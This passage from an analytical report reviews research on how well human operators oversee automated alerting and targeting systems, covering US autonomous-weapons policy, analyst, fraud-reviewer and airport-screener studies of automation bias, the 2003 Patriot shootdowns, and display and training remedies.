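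The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and anything that isn't a weapon system, so it doesn't apply to software that isolates a laptop. It probably doesn't apply to the space and missile threat software either, although it could apply to a weapon that acts on that software's alerts.

Officials have repeatedly described the policy as stricter than it is. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects an army colonel who said in 2021 that the policy required a person to authorise every engagement. In June 2026, a defence official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the current version had always kept a human operator in the loop.

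These rules may be changing. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the January 2023 directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. In a letter a week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee backed a draft law that would require appropriate levels of human judgement. A law would be harder for the Pentagon to change than its own directive.

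### Whether a veto lasting seconds is real control

Supporters of faster automation argue that people can't keep up with some attacks. Barrett reports for Military Times that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, said drones arrive in large numbers and leave only seconds to respond. Hiatt wants people to begin in the loop and move outside it as they come to trust the system. Epirus sells such systems, so it has a financial interest in the military agreeing with him.

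The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, makes a similar argument. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. The doctrine suggests that the speed of future war may require complete autonomy, but also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official responded that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

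Lost communications could also make a veto impossible. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the military needs autonomous weapons for places where it can't rely on a radio link. It also objects to the term "loop", because people don't continuously supervise many conventional weapons either, and argues that the important human judgement comes before the weapon is deployed. This is convincing for a missile fired at a target that someone has chosen, but less so for a defensive system that stays on for weeks, because the commander approves a type of target without seeing the individual cases.

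The main objection to a very short veto is that the operator has no time to use it properly. Suppose the operator has five seconds to stop a response, and judgements take the same 20 seconds on average. Even with no queue, the operator would finish only 22% of them in time. With two alerts a minute, that falls to 8%. The operator could press "stop" every time, but that would in effect change the default without judging the case.

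More time doesn't guarantee a good decision. In 2009, Ramos was leading a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised his men to fire, but they hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions in the evidence might have helped, but he still wants a person to make the decision. His account supports giving people better information, though one incident can't show whether a person or a machine would make fewer mistakes overall.

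A team can test whether its operators' veto works. It could stage 20 cases in which the software proposes a wrong response and mix them into a busy shift, with the actual response disabled. If the operators stop only two, the team should treat the system as automatic and limit the software to responses the team would accept without a veto.

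## How well people judge alerts under time pressure

Researchers have planted errors in the advice given to security analysts and airport screeners to see how they respond, and describe two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to let a system's advice replace one's own judgement, even when the advice is wrong. The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to ignore a system's alarms after too many false ones.

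A hurried operator can add a wrong "not a threat" label to the training data in two ways. If the software marks a data theft as harmless and the operator agrees, the label confirms the software's mistake. If the software raises a correct alert and the operator dismisses it, training on the label would lower a score that was right.

### Security analysts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a trial of Microsoft's own AI agent for sorting emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Each of 167 professional analysts judged 25 emails. One group worked without the agent, and another saw its verdict and a short reason for each email. A third group received the emails in the agent's order but didn't know an agent was involved. The analysts' pay depended partly on speed and accuracy.

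The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted some. Each queue contained one malicious email that the agent appeared to have cleared for a plausible but false reason, and one harmless email that it appeared to have flagged.

| Emails in each queue | Agent's verdict | Wrong answers with the agent | Wrong answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 malicious | Right | 12% | 18% |
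| 19 harmless | Right | 14% | 35% |
| 1 malicious | Wrong | 46% | 17% |
| 1 harmless | Wrong | 54% | 48% |

These rates imply that analysts with the agent were right about 83% of the time, compared with 68% for those without it. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. But when the agent had wrongly cleared a threat, analysts who saw its verdict were nearly three times as likely to miss the threat as those who didn't.

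Bono had told the analysts that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right, so it was reasonable to give them some weight. Suppose the agent clears 100 emails and 5 of them are malicious. At the rates in the table, analysts who see its verdicts would raise about 13 false alarms and miss 2.3 threats. Without the verdicts, they would raise about 33 false alarms and miss 0.85 threats. Showing the verdicts is better only if a missed threat is less than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. The earlier threshold examples used a ratio of 200, at which hiding the verdicts would be better.

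Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't review cleared emails, because they mostly agree with the agent. This rule accounts for most of the trial's main result, that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many threats per minute. However, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts still caught 54% of the threats it had wrongly cleared, and under this rule they would catch none. A team could compromise by having analysts check a random sample of cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdicts.

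The trial also provides some evidence that analysts didn't blindly accept the agent's verdicts. Analysts with the agent spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 minutes for those without it. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but they match its totals only as minutes.) Analysts with the agent were not significantly more likely to accept a false "malicious" verdict. But each analyst saw only one such email, so the trial could easily have missed an increase of 10 or even 20 percentage points.

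Software can also help analysts without giving a verdict. *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, presented at a workshop in February 2025) reports two studies at a commercial security centre. In the first, five junior analysts thought aloud during 400 investigations. They often skipped relevant evidence and switched back and forth between sources. The researchers then built a tool with four tabs, which cover the rule that triggered the alert, related alerts, the machine involved and evidence of an attack. The tool fills in some facts automatically and offers ready-made searches for others.

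A year later, four other junior analysts used the tool on 18 of the same alerts, producing 36 investigations. They took a median of 5.5 actions to investigate a real attack, compared with 8 in the first study. They also gathered a wider range of evidence. When investigating attacks, they always looked at related alerts, which the first group had done only half the time. The tool didn't reduce the number of actions on harmless alerts, and it may have slowed investigations of the simplest ones, because analysts kept looking for evidence after they had enough to dismiss the alert.

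The main results don't include accuracy, and actions aren't a measure of time. The two groups were also very small and worked a year apart. But Kersten and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which following the same four steps raised the odds of a correct classification by 167%. With that increase, an analyst who is normally right 60% of the time would be right about 80% of the time.

*ContextBuddy* (2025) describes an assistant that learns which context analysts look for and shows only that. In a test with 13 people, 12 of them new to intrusion detection, decisions took 24% less time than when participants saw every feature, and accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%. This gain of 21.1 percentage points is often quoted as 21.1%. It disappeared when participants could also open the full list of features, though tiredness may have contributed because that condition always came last. If the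 benefit does depend on hiding information, a security team would have to accept that the assistant might hide the only feature that reveals a new kind of attack.

### Fraud reviewers

Fraud review resembles alert triage because a model scores each payment and people judge the uncertain ones. Two experiments tested the same three professional analysts on payments to an online retailer. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) showed them the transaction alone, then added the model's score, and finally the six features that contributed most to the score. The features came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, an explanation method for decision trees.

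Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, made the task more realistic. They used the real share of fraudulent payments, about 15%, instead of the half used in the first experiment. They let analysts escalate doubtful cases and measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. They also tested two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time stamp.

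| What analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds | 2022: revenue lost | 2022: fraud caught | 2022: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62% | 60 | 9.5% | 49% | 79 |
| With score | 51% | 45 | 8.9% | 49% | 51 |
| With score and SHAP | 60% | 46 | 9.7% | 38% | 67 |
| With score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 43 | 10.0% | 41% | 66 |
| With score and LIME | 59% | 50 | 11.6% | 39% | 58 |
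| With score and random features | – | – | 9.0% | 39% | 56 |
| With score and irrelevant features | – | – | 9.7% | 30% | 62 |

The score made analysts faster in both studies, but its effect on accuracy differed. In the 2021 study, it reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing. In the 2022 study, it improved accuracy, mainly because analysts rejected fewer legitimate payments, though this barely changed the revenue lost.

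The results for explanations are more consistent. They did not significantly improve decisions in either study compared with the score alone. In the 2022 study, they added 6 to 16 seconds per payment, and the fake explanations did about as well as the real ones. The share of fraud caught was also about 10 percentage points lower with real explanations than with the score alone, though this could be chance because each condition included only about 75 fraudulent payments.

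The 2022 times include ten minutes that the method adds for each escalated payment. Showing analysts the score reduced escalations from 5.9% to 2.2%, which would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment, so the analysts themselves were probably only about six seconds faster.

Explanations also made the analysts more confident. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, the condition with the highest losses. This is another reason to check the accuracy of confident verdicts before giving them more weight in training.

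The experiments had only three analysts, who went through the conditions in a fixed order. They saw SHAP explanations first and fake ones last, so by the end they may have learned to ignore explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues found some signs of this. The experiments are much better evidence that a list of features doesn't automatically help than that no explanation could.

### Airport screeners with 15 seconds to decide

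Many airports give screeners 15 seconds to judge an X-ray image. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested 98 professional screeners under that limit. Each judged 384 images, including 16 with a bomb built into an electronic device. The screeners were split into three groups. The first saw the devices in separate trays and had no help. The second saw them in trays with a simulated detector that drew a red frame around possible explosives. The third had the same detector but saw the devices inside packed bags. The detector flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 images that had no bomb.

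| | Devices in trays | Devices in packed bags |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged bombs that screeners dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| Unflagged bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |

The same screeners therefore ignored many correct alarms and missed most of the bombs that the detector had missed. The detector helped them find more bombs in trays than the group without it, but they still found only about half of those and 40% of the bombs in bags, while the detector alone flagged 75%. If an airport retrained its detector on verdicts like these, 54 of every 100 bombs it had correctly flagged in bags would be labeled harmless in the training data.

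Huegli and colleagues attribute the result in the second row to over-reliance on the detector. That is plausible, but these bombs were also very hard to see. The study had no group that screened packed bags without a detector, so it can't show how many of the unflagged bombs screeners would have found on their own.

Screeners had reason to doubt the alarms, since only 12 of 46 (26%) were right. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, varied the detector's reliability in a test of 122 screeners and found that their willingness to follow alarms depended on the share that were right. Hügli and colleagues advise giving operators clear instructions on how to respond when that share is below half. In most of the alert queues described earlier, it is far below half.

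A red frame can also draw attention away from a different threat. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), 99 screeners searched for bombs, guns and knives using a detector designed to find only explosives. For some groups, the detector sometimes framed a harmless area of a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere. These groups' miss rate for knives was about 8 percentage points higher. An explanation of a network alert could have the same effect, as in the earlier example of a harmless long connection listed above a port scan.

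Screeners in the 2025 study found more than 90% of the bombs, far more than in the 2022 study. The detector's alarms were right 60% of the time, which may have helped, but the 2022 bombs were also much better hidden. A cue is most useful when the operator can tell from the evidence whether it is right.

Experience also affects how much an automated aid helps. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) gave 30 certified screeners and 31 students 20 seconds to find guns and knives. Half of each group had an automated aid, which improved the students' performance but not the screeners'. The results for *ContextBuddy*, which come almost entirely from beginners, may therefore overstate what experienced analysts would gain.

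### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US air-defence system that classifies objects on its radar and can launch missiles at them. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for this class were too broad for the threat from Iraq because they covered missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's flight path met them.

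The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They could see the system's classification, and the aircraft had not answered an electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of nearby air traffic. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed if the crew had waited.

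On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and found in a 2005 summary that the system ran largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. This arrangement suits a heavy missile attack. But Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a very low error rate could cause deaths.

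Automation bias is a reasonable description of the crew's decision in the Tornado case, but the crew also had little to check the classification against. The missing reply seemed to support it, and they had no easy way to find out that the equipment had failed. An extra minute would have helped mainly by giving them time to see the aircraft move in ways that didn't fit the classification. A detailed explanation of the classification might even have made them more certain, since the track really did match the criteria.

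### When an explanation is worth reading

In the fraud experiments, explanations that listed features added reading time without significantly improving decisions, so they would lengthen any queue. The results don't support the usual argument that explanations let people see when a model is wrong, at least for this type of explanation.

A convincing reason might also lead people to accept wrong advice. Bono's results fit this concern, because the threats that analysts missed came with plausible reasons for dismissing them. However, none of the trial's three groups saw the verdict without the reason, so we can't tell how much harm the reason did.

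Supporters can reply that an explanation helps when checking it is quicker than investigating from scratch. Suppose an operator reads the explanation, checks it, and starts a normal investigation only if the check doesn't settle the case. On average, this saves time if

share of alerts settled by the check > (reading time + checking time) / time to investigate from scratch

If an operator takes five seconds to read an explanation and another five to check it, and a normal judgement takes 20 seconds, the check must settle more than half of the alerts to save time overall. If a normal investigation takes five minutes, the check needs to settle only about one in 30. The same explanation could therefore be very useful to an analyst investigating a possible intrusion but a waste of time for someone with seconds to respond to a drone.

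The check also has to use evidence from outside the model. An operator can look up whether a server is installing scheduled updates, but confirming that "the hour added 0.3 to the score" would only verify the model's calculation, not show whether the activity was harmless. The fraud analysts made a similar point in interviews with Amarasinghe and colleagues. They wanted to know how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and suggested using the explanation to rearrange the screen so that they didn't have to scan the whole transaction.

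### Training and display

A short training session on the system's mistakes doesn't necessarily stop those mistakes from misleading operators. In the 2025 baggage study, Huegli and colleagues told screeners that a red frame might appear in the wrong place and gave them 66 practice images with feedback. Screeners still missed more knives when the frame was misplaced. Everyone had the same practice, so the study couldn't measure how much it helped. Bono's analysts knew the agent's approximate error rates and still missed nearly half of the threats it wrongly cleared.

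The security centre in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* introduced its AI assistant more gradually. Two of its researchers used the assistant in their own triage until they were comfortable relying on it to close tickets. They then offered it to experienced analysts, after briefing them on its limits and telling them not to treat its output as authoritative. This is sensible, but because only experienced analysts took part and each chose whether to use the assistant, the results can't isolate the effect of the briefing. A team could test training by giving it to a random half of its operators and comparing how often each half accepts new planted errors.

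Another remedy is to have operators examine the evidence and record an answer before they see the system's verdict. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared showing advice before and after people gave their own answers. According to the paper, showing advice afterwards slows people down, but earlier research found that it makes them less likely to accept wrong advice. The researchers expected time pressure to increase over-reliance mainly when the advice came first. Time pressure did affect how people behaved in their experiment, so a display that works well without a deadline needs to be tested again with one.

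Recording a first answer also helps with tuning, because it gives the team a label that the operator can't have copied from the system. The team doesn't need a first answer for every alert. If each one takes an extra 15 seconds, collecting them on a random 10% of 1,009 daily alerts would take about 25 minutes a day.

A third remedy is a brief cue with details available on request. The evidence is mixed. *ContextBuddy*'s short selection of features helped beginners, but only when they couldn't open the rest. Chavaillaz and colleagues let people with the aid choose no help, a warning about the whole bag or a frame around the suspicious object. The students benefited from these options, but the experienced screeners didn't. Neither result shows that brief cues are better than full explanations for experienced operators. Kersten's tool, which organises evidence into tabs, is promising for investigations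 that last several minutes, but nobody has shown that it makes them more accurate.

When people have only seconds, it may be better to run a further check on every alarm than to ask them to judge whether it is right. Both the 2022 and 2025 baggage studies recommend sending every flagged bag for a second search, by hand or with a test for traces of explosives. With the detector from the 2022 study, that would mean searching about 90 of every 1,000 harmless bags. The screener would still look at the image for weapons the detector missed. The equivalent in a computer network is to isolate a suspicious laptop briefly, as described earlier. In both settings, the team must be able to handle the extra checks.
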